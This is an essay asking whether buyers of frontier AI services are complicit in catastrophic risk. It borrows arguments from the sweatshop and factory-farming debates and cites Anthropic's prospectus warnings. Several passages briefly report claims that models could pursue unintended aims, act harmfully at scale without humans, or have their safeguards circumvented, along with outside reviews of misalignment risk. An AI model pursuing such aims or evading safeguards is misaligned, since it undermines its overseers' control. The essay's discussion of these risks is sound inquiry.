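# Are customers complicit in the risks of frontier AI development?

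## Who pays for frontier AI and what complicity means

Customer complicity in AI risk is a question in applied ethics about whether people and companies that buy AI services share responsibility for the dangers of developing the technology. It arises because frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and customers' payments help finance the work. The best-known of these labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In this debate, a catastrophe means mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or harm on a similar scale. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about buying sweatshop clothes and factory-farmed meat.

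Customers of frontier AI labs include people who pay $20 a month for a chatbot that helps them draft letters and plan meals, and companies that spend $1 million a year on access to a lab's models, which they build into the software that answers their own customers' queries. Claude Pro, a subscription to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, costs $20 a month, according to *Meet the father of Claude* on the investment site inter.capital. As of April 2026, more than 1,000 customers were spending with Anthropic at a rate above $1 million a year, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

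### How the money reaches a lab

Subscribers pay a flat fee, while companies more often pay by use. Labs charge them for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that a model reads or writes. These fees come with no minimum commitment and are Anthropic's largest source of revenue, according to inter.capital. Some firms instead sign fixed-rate contracts for reserved capacity.

A firm can also buy through an intermediary. According to the research firm Sacra, Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude on their cloud platforms, where developers can build it into their own products. The firm may therefore finance a lab without seeing the lab's name on any invoice. Someone who buys an accounting program with a model inside it is a step further removed, and may not know that part of the price goes to a lab.

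People who pay nothing can still bring in money if a lab shows them advertisements. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not do this and has no plan to. Google DeepMind, however, belongs to a company whose main business is advertising.

Morningstar estimates that businesses supply roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so an accusation of complicity against its customers falls mostly on businesses. A company that spends $1 million a year pays as much as about 4,200 subscribers.

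Customers stand further from a lab's decisions than the other groups that keep it running. An investor hands over money so that the lab can grow, gains if it does, and usually gets a vote. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, each Class A share carries one vote, although a single share held by the founders' company outweighs all the others with 50.1% of the voting power on most matters. Employees build the models, and Anthropic's will hold a class of stock with votes on a few questions. Suppliers of chips and computing take money from the lab. (Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on both sides, since they rent computers to Anthropic and resell its models.)

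Customers pay for a service and get no vote or share of the profits. Nor do they have to want the lab to build anything more powerful. A $20 subscriber might be content if the chatbot never improved again. But customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic would still owe its cloud suppliers, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

### The charge against customers

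The case for complicity has four premises:

1. Frontier labs impose a serious risk of catastrophe on people who have not agreed to bear it.
2. It is wrong of them to do so.
3. Customers' money supports the labs in doing it.
4. Anyone who knowingly supports a wrong is complicit in it.

If all four are true, a customer who knows what the labs are doing is complicit in it.

Complicity is responsibility for one's part in a wrong committed mainly by someone else, whom criminal law calls the principal. When one person robs a bank and another drives the getaway car, the robber is the principal and the driver is complicit. In frontier AI development, the principal, if there is one, is the lab.

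The word "knowingly" excludes some customers. The buyer of the accounting program doesn't know that a lab is involved. The million-dollar company can hardly claim ignorance, since it chose its supplier and signed terms with it. The subscriber is somewhere in between, and may have seen a headline or two about what AI companies say about their own products.

### What the labs and their reviewers say about the risk

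A company that offers shares to the American public has to tell investors what could go wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing spends about 94 of its roughly 300 pages on this. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence, which describes concerns raised inside and outside the company that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic adds that such systems might take harmful actions at scale with no human involved, and that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got round them before.

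*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic also accepts that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them. Nolan highlighted another admission, that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers could not pay for the damage, the people who suffered it would bear the cost.

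The risk warnings in a prospectus may overstate the danger, because lawyers write them partly to protect the company from its own shareholders, which gives it reason to list remote dangers beside likely ones. The sentence about humanity also gives no probability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company instead understates the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and in the passive voice, in order to sound like a normal business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been blunter elsewhere. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but that figure covers AI from every developer, so it isn't an estimate of the risk that Anthropic's own work adds.

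Premise 1 is also about consent. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company counts what AI could cost its shareholders but omits the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, keeps a register of 103 AI risks, drawn partly from court cases and investigations, and argues that most of the people AI has already harmed never consented to the risk. One example is a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. That harm is far smaller than extinction, but consent matters even more when nobody can opt out of the danger. Unlike investors, who accept a financial risk when they read the warnings and buy anyway, the neighbours have not accepted any risk.

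Outside reviewers take a milder view of the models that exist today. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Misalignment here means that models pursue aims their makers did not intend. (The company had previously rated this risk "very low", as a blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).) The reviewers, writing for METR, a research organisation that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI, gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or training methods, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

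This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much wider access to company data for a second review, on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

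This should reassure customers only a little. If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, there is less reason for comfort as they get stronger, and labs use their money to make them stronger. The charge of complicity is much more about that development than about the chatbot customers use today.

Experts disagree about how large the risk from future models is, and some think it is very small. The question here is what follows for customers if the risk is serious.

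### Why there must be a wrong

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. Every driver imposes risks on strangers without asking them, and so does every airline that flies over houses. Whether imposing a risk is wrong depends on how big it is, who benefits, and what would happen otherwise. A lab can therefore admit that it puts everyone in some danger and still deny that it wrongs them.

Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top" in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted. Anthropic hopes to raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly, and Amodei has concluded that this works far better from the frontier than from behind it. The prospectus passages that ABC News quotes also describe hoped-for benefits, including faster science and cures for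 major diseases, if people manage the technology well.

If Anthropic's risk-taking is justified, its customers are not complicit, no matter how much they paid or knew, because there is no wrong for them to take part in. Similarly, someone who drives a friend to the bank to withdraw the friend's own savings is not an accomplice to robbery.

But this defence holds only if the lab is more careful than its rivals and influences them, which Calvin doubted. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin's list included Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its retreat from a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and answered with a list of steps that had cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to companies based in China.

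Not every lab can use the same defence. The less responsible labs cannot justify themselves as the responsible alternative, so customers of different labs may be in different moral positions. A justification might also cover building frontier models but not every shortcut a lab takes to build them. The lab's customers could then be complicit in the unjustified shortcuts at most.

### Where the four views divide

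The argument works only if "supports" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4, but the word has two possible meanings. It may mean that the money makes a difference, so that the outcome would have been better or worse without it. Or it may mean only that the money helps fund development, even if the lab would have done exactly the same without it. On the first meaning, premise 4 is easy to believe but premise 3 is hard to show, because $20 is very little to a company that takes in billions. On the second, premise 3 is plainly true of most paying customers, but premise 4 is open to doubt, because it is unclear why a contribution that changes nothing should make anyone responsible.

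There are four views on these premises. Some philosophers defend premise 3 in its demanding sense. They say that one subscription will probably change nothing but has a small chance of changing something large, and that this chance may be enough to count. They don't need premise 4, because in their view any wrong in a purchase comes from its possible effects.

Others emphasize premise 4 and hold that paying is a way of taking part, whether or not the payment changes anything. Someone who gives a coin to a collection for a bad cause has taken part in it, even if the collectors had already met their target. On this view, the small size of a $20 payment does not excuse the subscriber.

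People who defend paying for frontier AI reject different premises. Anyone persuaded by Amodei will reject premise 2. A person can also reject premise 3 by arguing that a single payment has no effect, or that money paid to the most careful lab does good. Some deny premise 4, arguing that buying a useful product from a company does not mean joining in everything the company does.

The last group thinks customers should act together. They accept premises 1 and 2, and premise 3 as a claim about customers as a body, whether or not it is true of each customer. They differ over the conclusion. They care less about whether the subscriber is guilty for paying $20 than about whether subscribers will organise and whether the million-dollar company will use its position to make demands of the lab.

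### Sweatshops and factory farms

A sweatshop is a factory, often one that makes clothes or shoes, where people work long hours for very low pay in bad or dangerous conditions. The brands usually do not own the factory and place their orders through contractors. When the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, more than 1,100 people died, many of them garment workers whose factories supplied Western brands. A shopper who had bought one of the shirts had not hired those workers or put them in that building. Philosophers asked whether the purchase still made the shopper complicit in the wrong, and whether the right response was to stop buying or to join others in pressing for safer factories. Some defenders of sweatshops rejected the equivalent of premise 2 for that industry, arguing that the owners did no wrong because the workers had chosen these jobs over worse ones.

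Factory farms raise very large numbers of animals as cheaply as possible, often indoors and in close confinement. Some keep sows in crates too narrow to turn round in. Many philosophers, most famously Peter Singer, think this is gravely wrong and have concluded that people should stop buying the meat. The difficulty with this argument lay in premise 3. Producers slaughter billions of chickens, and one shopper's decision not to buy a chicken does not obviously spare any, because shops order chickens by the case and farms plan production by the shed. If not buying a chicken spares none, it is hard to say what harm buying one does.

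## The view that each purchase counts through its expected effect

The inefficacy objection is that one purchase is too small to be wrong because of its effects. It is most serious for consequentialists, who judge an act only by whether things would have gone better without it. They may think factory farming is terrible and still have no grounds for objecting to any of the individual purchases that sustain it. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, thought this more worrying for consequentialists than the usual complaints, because their theory seems to fail in its treatment of results, the only thing it uses to judge acts.

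Peter Singer gave the standard reply in 1980, and Alastair Norcross restated it in 2004. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) quotes both passages at length before arguing against them. Norcross supposed that 250 million Americans each eat 25 chickens a year, and that the industry would not cut production until 10,000 of them gave up chicken. Those 10,000 people eat 250,000 chickens a year between them. Someone who gives up chicken therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the industry breed 250,000 fewer, an expected reduction of 25 a year, which is the number that person used to eat. Norcross did not know whether 10,000 was the right number but thought it did not matter, because a higher number would make the effect rarer and larger in the same proportion.

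### Kagan's butcher

Kagan illustrated the calculation with a butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate after every 25 sales. Only every 25th sale triggers an order, which puts another 25 chickens through a factory farm.

Kagan imagines a light over the counter that is usually green and turns yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. A shopper who saw green could buy a chicken without affecting any others, and one who saw yellow would know that buying one meant 25 more. Real counters have no such light. All the shopper knows is that there is a 1 in 25 chance of yellow. The expected effect (each possible effect multiplied by its probability, added up) is:

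(1/25 × 25 chickens) + (24/25 × 0 chickens) = 1 chicken

If the trigger is some other number, T, the shopper has a 1 in T chance of causing an order of T chickens, so the expected effect is still one chicken. The shopper therefore does not need to know how the shop places its orders.

Kagan also generalizes the argument to any harm that many people cause together. Suppose n people do something, one of them unknowingly sets off a total harm B, and together they get a total benefit g. Each person has a 1 in n chance of setting off the harm, so each act has an expected harm of B/n and a benefit of g/n. If B is greater than g, then B/n is greater than g/n, so each act in a practice that does more harm than good overall also does more harm than good in expectation. In the chicken example, Kagan simply assumes that the bird suffers more than the diner enjoys.

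Kagan points out that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, rather than on who buys the 25th chicken. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, all 25 make a difference, because the butcher would not have reordered had any one of them stayed away. If 67 people buy one, nobody makes a difference, because the butcher orders two crates and would have ordered two for 66. This is true even of the 50th customer, since the next person in the queue would have made the 50th purchase instead. A shopper's chance of making a difference is therefore the chance that the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If she has no reason to think one total more likely than another, that chance is again 1 in 25, and the expected effect is again one chicken.

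The answer is one only under three conditions. The shop's orders must keep pace with its sales, so that T sales lead to an order of about T chickens. The harm must increase in steps, each at a certain number of purchases. And the shopper must have no special information about how near the next step is. To illustrate the last condition, Kagan imagines a caller who proves to a shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. The shopper's purchase would be the 67th, and the harm doesn't increase at 67, so the purchase's expected effect is zero. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to it, unless it encourages other people to eat chicken, but he thinks such cases are rare. Much of the later debate is about whether ordinary shoppers already know roughly what the caller would tell them.

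### Harms that may have no threshold

Some harms seem to have no threshold at which one more act makes a difference. Kagan discusses a torture machine with 1,000 switches and a different person at each, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. One switch raises the current so little that the victim cannot feel the change, but with all 1,000 on, the victim is in agony. If no single switch makes the pain worse, then nobody has even a small chance of doing harm, and the expected harm from each switch is zero.

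Kagan argues that no such machine is possible. Suppose someone asks the victim "Are you in pain?" after each switch. The answer is no at the start and yes at the end, so it must change at some switch. The victim must feel something different at that switch, which makes it a threshold.

In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky replied that Kagan's argument runs into a problem of vagueness. If someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, eventually there is no heap, but few people conclude that one particular grain made the difference. "In pain" may be vague in the same way. The victim's answer about whether they are in pain has to change somewhere, but in borderline cases it could change without any change in how they feel. Similarly, someone watching a red light fade slowly to orange will stop calling it red at some moment, but could as easily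 have stopped a moment earlier. If Nefsky is right, Kagan has not shown that every collective harm has a threshold, or therefore that calculations of chance can deal with them all.

*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, a 2013 blog post answering Nefsky, offers consequentialists a reply. It suggests that people misdescribe these cases, and that either many of the acts each do a very small amount of harm or a few of them do a large amount. Which of these is true makes little difference to a calculation of expected effects. The reply is plausible for pain, but it requires that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, which Kagan found hard to believe. The dispute matters less for chicken, because farms hatch whole birds and each bird suffers separately.

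Nefsky also doubted that the existence of a threshold implies an expected harm, although Budolfson notes that Nefsky's 2011 paper doesn't explain in detail what is wrong with that inference. In a later survey, Nefsky drew on Budolfson's account. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), the worry there is that people may learn enough about supply chains to be confident that they are far from any threshold.

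### Budolfson's buffers

Budolfson's main example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts and sells them online. The shirts cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 at the start of every month, though for years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. A neighbour buys the leftovers and burns them in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time.

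Sale number 18,001 is therefore a threshold, and crossing it adds 5,000 shirts. Singer, Norcross and Kagan's reasoning implies that a customer should expect one purchase to lead to about one more shirt. That would require a 1 in 5,000 chance of landing exactly on the threshold, and a customer who knows Richard's sales record can see that the chance is much lower. The customer might allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that this month's sales will total from 17,501 to 18,500, and think each of those thousand totals equally likely. The chance of exactly 18,001 is then one in a million, so the expected effect is 5,000 divided by a million, or one two-hundredth of a shirt.

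So a bigger effect balances a smaller chance only when the customer has no idea how close sales are to the threshold. If the customer has some idea, the average effect of all purchases is a poor guide to the expected effect of one.

Budolfson thinks meat is like this. Some of it passes its date on the supermarket shelf or in the wholesaler's cold store and is made into dog food or feed for other animals. Every stage between the shopper and the farm has a little slack of this kind, which acts as a buffer that can absorb one purchase more or less. The buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. Budolfson compares the shopper to a voter who knows that one candidate has a solid lead. Even if the lead is only a few points, the chance of casting the deciding vote in a large electorate is almost nil.

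Budolfson also argues that even if one shopper somehow moved the price of cattle by a cent, the number of cattle would hardly change. Ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed, and those who rent grazing from the government raise as many as their permits allow. When conditions turn against them, they may feed the herd less instead of shrinking it. He gives electricity as another example. Someone who switches off the lights at home changes the local voltage too little for any power station to measure, and the change on the meter is lost to rounding when the company totals its readings.

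The same thing could happen in a supermarket. Suppose a shop orders 500 chickens every week, sells about 480, and would cut its order to 475 only if sales fell below 450. The first 30 customers to give up a weekly chicken save none, and the 31st saves 25 a week, so the average across all 31 is about 0.8 of a chicken each. But someone who knew these figures, and knew that nobody else was thinking of giving up chicken, could buy one without worrying that it would affect the shop's order.

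Such a buffer is also a problem for small groups. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on the same blog as the reply to Nefsky, raises the question of how many people would have to change their habits to overcome the buffers. If ten customers of this supermarket gave up chicken together, they would achieve no more than one customer acting alone. So Budolfson's argument, if it works, counts against small joint efforts as well as individual ones.

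### What a shopper can know

In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman respond to Budolfson's economic argument. They agree that the expected effect of a purchase depends on what the buyer knows about the thresholds, and that an economy could in principle be so unresponsive that one purchase had no effect. But they deny that real shoppers know anything useful about where the thresholds are.

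They consider two ways a buffer might work. An egg producer might fill a local warehouse and restock it only when it was nearly empty. In that case the buffer is just a large crate, and Kagan's calculation goes through with a bigger T. Or a shop might always lose a certain number of chickens because tracking every bird would cost more than it saved. That waste stays the same whether or not the shopper buys a chicken, so it doesn't affect whether the purchase triggers an order. Either way, a shopper who knows that a shop throws food out still doesn't know how close it is to changing its order. A full bin could even mean that the shop has been ordering too much and is about to cut back.

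The comparison with voting fails here because voters have polls and past results to show how close an election is, while shoppers have no published figures on how close a supermarket is to ordering another crate. A vote also counts in only one election, whereas an unsold chicken is still in stock when the shop next decides what to order. Purchases that miss one threshold therefore bring the next one nearer. In Budolfson's example, the leftover shirts fall apart at the end of the month, so nothing carries over. I would not put much weight on this carry-over for fresh chicken, which also goes off within days, but it is a good point about eggs and frozen meat.

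McMullen and Halteman accept that most farms raise as many animals as they can hold, whatever the price. They say this is normal in a competitive industry, where profits are low and the weakest farms are always close to shutting down. When demand falls, most farms carry on as before, but one somewhere fails to get its next contract or sells its land. They also estimate how much production changes at each step. A large American chicken farm raises about 329,000 birds a year, or roughly 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay a delivery by one day, a purchase has about a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 birds.

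McMullen and Halteman are more convincing about what shoppers know. Richard's customer knows the sales record, the print run and the trigger, while a supermarket shopper usually knows none of these. Demand for chicken drifts over the years by much more than any shop's margin, so shops must cross thresholds regularly, and a shopper cannot tell when. This counts against a reply Budolfson could make, that shoppers don't need the figures if shops generally keep enough stock to stay away from their thresholds.

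Philosophers still disagree. Norcross (2020) argues that the attacks on the original calculations fail. Barrett and Raskoff (2023), in *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, judge that the attempts to show that individual vegans have an effect are unsuccessful, or inconclusive at best.

### When someone else buys the chicken

Even if one person's decision not to buy affects the market, other people may offset part of the effect. Lower demand lowers the price, which leads others to buy more. How much more depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which producers cut output after the same fall in price.

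Suppose some buyers give up 1% of all the chicken sold. The price has to fall until the gap closes. If the elasticity of supply is 2 and that of demand is 0.5, a fall of 0.4% is enough, because farmers then produce 0.8% less and other people buy 0.2% more. Production falls by 0.8 of a chicken for each one given up. In general:

fall in production per unit given up = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

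The answer would be zero if farmers did not respond to price at all, because other people would eat everything the vegetarian left, and close to one if farmers responded very strongly.

The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk, in *Compassion, by the Pound*, estimated this fraction for six foods. Tomasik (2009), in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound*, gives the figures from a draft of the book:

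| Given up by one person | Fall in the total |
|---|---|
| 1 lb of milk | 0.56 lb |
| 1 lb of beef | 0.68 lb |
| 1 lb of veal | 0.69 lb |
| 1 lb of pork | 0.74 lb |
| 1 lb of chicken | 0.76 lb |
| 1 egg | 0.91 egg |

These fractions scale down Kagan's result but don't replace it. A shopper with a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order of 25 chickens now has an expected effect of about 0.76 of a chicken instead of one.

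Beef and milk come low in the table partly because herds take a long time to grow or shrink. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Misapplied economics and overwrought estimates* concludes from this that Norwood and Lusk measured the short-run effect, and that the long-run effect should be larger. McMullen and Halteman likewise expect the long-run effect to be close to one for one, since farms that lose money eventually leave the industry and the price recovers. They concede that nobody has good measurements of long-run supply for particular kinds of meat. Others in the discussion object that a smaller industry would use less of the worst land and the most expensive water, so meat would stay a little cheaper and other people would keep eating a little more of it.

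The figures may also be too low for someone who gives up several foods at once. Rose (2019) asked *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?* on a forum for effective altruists, and someone later replied that when a person gives up only chicken, it gets cheaper and other people switch to it from pork and beef. Giving up all three, by contrast, makes all three cheaper, so other people have less reason to switch to chicken. The size of the effect is much less well established than its direction. Rose had also found a much wider range for chicken, from 0.06 to 0.7, in a report whose publisher no longer stood by its quality.

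### What follows for someone who pays for AI

On this view, whether a subscriber does wrong depends on what the lab does with the money. If an extra $20 in revenue might lead the lab to buy more computing power and finish a dangerous model sooner, the subscriber has to weigh the chance of that, and the harm that could follow, against the good the subscription does. If the payment has no expected effect on the danger, the subscriber does no wrong by paying, even if they know the lab is acting very badly.

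Each part of the chicken debate has a counterpart in the AI case. Investors' money could act as a buffer if it lets a lab keep spending the same amount when a few subscribers leave. Other customers could use the computing capacity that a departing subscriber frees, much as other shoppers buy the cheaper chicken. An AI customer may know more than a shopper does, because a lab that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts, but those accounts cover past spending and rarely show how close the lab is to a point where a little more revenue would change a decision. It is also unclear whether the harm from one catastrophe can be added up in the way that harm to many separate chickens can.

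The inefficacy objection is weaker when applied to a company that spends $1 million a year. A caterer who buys 25 chickens at once from Kagan's butcher is certain to trigger an order. Spending $1 million might not change anything at a large lab, but it is much more likely to than buying one subscription.

Customers also can't excuse themselves by pointing out that almost any money might reach a lab in the end. The philosopher Ted Warfield made a similar point about meat, noting that a phone company's employees spend some of their wages on chicken. McMullen and Halteman calculated that a $100 phone bill puts about 1.6 cents into meat and eggs. If purchases count through their expected effects, that is a reason to worry about buying chicken and not about paying the phone bill. Someone whose bank uses a chatbot is in much the same position as the person paying the phone bill.

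The view has one consequence that even some of its supporters may dislike. Budolfson imagines factory farmers who deliberately breed and waste so many extra animals that no single purchase could affect the total. On this view, by treating animals even worse than before, the farmers would make it innocent to buy their meat. Similarly, customers of a reckless lab would be blameless if it had so much of its investors' money that it could ignore its sales, while customers of a more cautious lab that spent only what it earned might not be. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a reason against paying that does not depend on the payment's effects.

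## The view that paying is taking part, whatever it changes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* describes a restaurant that Alma runs as a vanity project, holding the chef there against his will. She will serve the same meals however many people come, and she burns the money they pay. A diner does nothing to prolong the chef's captivity, so the visit has no expected harm, but eating there still seems wrong.

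One explanation is that the diner takes part in the wrong. The same could then be true of someone who pays a lab rich enough to ignore its sales. Philosophers who like this explanation disagree about what makes a payment count as taking part. Some look at what the payer intends, others at what the payer knows or at the role buyers play in a market.

### Kutz and the Dresden bombers

Christopher Kutz gave the best-known account of this view in *Complicity* (2000). He starts from the common beliefs that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. If both are true, no one is accountable when a large group does something terrible, because each member can say that it would have happened anyway.

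Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. According to Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, 8,000 men flew in 1,000 planes, and the fire probably killed 35,000 civilians without bringing victory any closer. More recent estimates of the deaths are nearer 25,000. If 999 planes had flown, just as many people would have died. Kutz thinks the crewmen are still accountable. Under his Complicity Principle, people are accountable for any wrong they intentionally take part in, "independently of the actual difference" they make.

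This kind of accountability is milder than guilt for 35,000 deaths. Levine thinks that nobody should accuse a crewman of homicide, but that the crewman owes regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany. An American who was at home in Iowa that night owes none of these. There would be something wrong with a crewman who said he didn't care because his plane had made no difference.

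A crewman's bombs helped to burn the city, even if it would have burned without them. So someone could agree with Kutz about the crewmen and still think that complicity requires some causal link. Kutz, however, thinks the crewmen are complicit in the deaths because they intended to contribute to something the group was doing together.

A typical subscriber doesn't seem to have that intention. Each crewman flew to help hit the target. The subscriber wants help with letters and meal plans, and the lab wants $20. Each gets something from the other without adopting the other's aims, as when someone buys a train ticket. If the lab announced that it would never train another model, the subscriber might not mind, whereas a crewman would have no reason to fly if his commanders called off the raid.

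Some customers do have the intention that Kutz's principle requires. A person who subscribes because they want a particular lab to build the most advanced AI first is trying to contribute to that project. Oddly, so is a person who chooses a lab for its caution and pays to help it stay ahead. If building frontier AI is wrong even for a careful lab, the principle applies to these conscientious customers but not to indifferent ones. The company that spends $1 million a year usually just wants software that works, but it comes closer to taking part if it tests unreleased models for the lab and suggests improvements.

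Levine raises a harder case about drivers on the Washington Beltway. Nearly everyone there speeds, and at least one person a day dies. The average driver doesn't make the road more dangerous than it already is, and might make it slightly more dangerous by slowing down. The drivers are all doing the same thing, but it is unclear whether they are doing it together, and much the same is true of subscribers.

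Lawford-Smith (2018), in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, concludes that Kutz's account does not make ordinary shoppers complicit in sweatshop labour. She first objects that the account spreads accountability too widely within a group. In her example, Manu knows that his workmates want to play rugby in the park, so he clears the pitch for them by shouting at some picnickers and kicking their plates. On her reading, Kutz's account makes the players accountable for what Manu did because he did it to help their game, and she finds that implausible.

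Kutz could drop that part of the theory and hold only that Manu shares in the game. But then the theory doesn't cover shoppers, because sweatshops are the companies' project. At most, shoppers together fail to resist, and hardly anyone buys a T-shirt in order to contribute to that failure. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, also thinks the principle needs changing, but wants to expand it.

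### Lepora and Goodin's four factors

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), think people can be complicit in a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's aim. They think it is enough to contribute to the wrong when one knows, or is in a position where one should know, that this will advance whatever the wrongdoer intends. Brock (2016), in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*, quotes two of their examples. In one, a person sells robbers a precision drill, knowing what they want it for. In the other, a thief would not have bothered to steal a painting without a fence, a dealer in stolen goods. Brock thinks shoppers are like the fence, since nobody would run a sweatshop if nobody bought its products.

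Lepora and Goodin still set a weak causal condition, which is that the act could contribute to the wrong, as far as the person can tell at the time, even if it turns out to contribute nothing. Their account therefore covers a payment that happens not to matter, but not a meal at Alma's restaurant, where the diner knows the money goes into the fire.

How much blame a complicit person deserves depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible they are for their own act, how much the act contributes or might contribute to that wrong, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose.

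**How bad the wrong is** doesn't differ between the subscriber and the company, and it can outweigh the other factors. Lepora and Goodin discuss a postman who delivers mail for the Nazis. He contributes very little to the Holocaust, and his work is almost certainly not essential to it. But they multiply that small contribution by the badness of the Holocaust and conclude that he might be quite blameworthy.

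The same multiplication makes a big difference with AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab with $20 billion a year in revenue creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. The expected toll is 8 million deaths. If customers' contributions matched their shares of revenue, the subscriber's $240 a year would account for about a tenth of a death and the company's $1 million for 400 deaths. With a risk of one in a million, the figures would be about 0.0001 and 0.4 deaths. Nobody knows which risk is nearer the truth. A share of revenue is also an average, which can be a poor guide to what one payment does, as Budolfson's T-shirt example showed.

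To judge responsibility, Lepora and Goodin ask whether the person acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew the principal was doing wrong. Both customers pay voluntarily, though a company whose competitors all use AI might say it had little choice. Both know where their money goes, unlike the buyer of the accounting program, who would probably escape blame by this test.

Lawford-Smith thinks the weakest point in the case against shoppers is whether they know they are contributing, since companies hide their supply chains and many people believe that one purchase never matters. With AI, the weakest point is more likely to be whether customers know that the lab is doing wrong. The labs talk openly about the danger, but well-informed people disagree about how large it is and whether a careful lab is justified in taking the risk. A subscriber who has thought about this and sides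 with Amodei may be mistaken without being negligent. A corporate customer has more time and staff to look into the question, so it has less excuse for never having asked.

**Contribution.** Lepora and Goodin divide this factor into six elements. The two customers might rate as follows:

| Element | Subscriber at $20 a month | Company at $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality: how likely it is that the lab needs the money, and how much of it | Almost nil | Small at a large lab, larger at a small one |
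| Proximity to the wrong | Distant, because the lab pools the money before spending it | Closer if it reserves capacity that the lab must then build |
| Reversibility | Easy to cancel, but the lab has already spent past fees | Slower to leave, because its software depends on the model |
| Repetition | Every month | Every day |
| Part in planning | None | Usually none |
| Whether each side responds to the other | The lab responds only to subscribers in bulk | Each may adjust to the other when they negotiate |

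Lepora and Goodin suggest combining the six elements into a weighted average between 0 and 100. Lawford-Smith rates shoppers low on centrality and planning and high on repetition, and predicts a high score overall. That prediction depends heavily on the weights. If centrality had half the weight, the subscriber could hardly score more than 50, however many months they paid.

Reversibility can be read in two ways. Lawford-Smith asks whether a shopper can undo the purchase by returning the goods. Brock asks whether anyone can undo the harm, and gives exposure to toxic chemicals as an example where nobody can. On Brock's reading, both AI customers get the worst possible rating, because extinction is permanent.

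**Shared purpose.** In the sweatshop case, Brock says that shoppers don't share the owners' purposes and would avoid exploitation if they easily could. The subscriber's attitude to AI risk may be much the same. The company's case is less clear. Neither it nor the lab wants a catastrophe, but the lab's purpose is to build and sell more capable models. If the company's plans rely on next year's model being better, it shares that purpose, even if it would gladly do without the risk. A subscriber who pays to try each new model on the day it comes out also shares it, in a smaller way.

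Lepora and Goodin treat disapproving of a wrong as the least that morality expects, so a customer who pays while deploring the AI race is less blameworthy than an enthusiast but still complicit.

### Lawford-Smith's verdict on shoppers

Using Lepora and Goodin's categories, Lawford-Smith finds that people who buy sweatshop goods can be complicit in three ways. Two of these are condoning the wrong, which means pardoning it, and conniving in it, which means deliberately overlooking it. She compares conniving with saying nothing when a friend recounts a racist remark he made on his travels.

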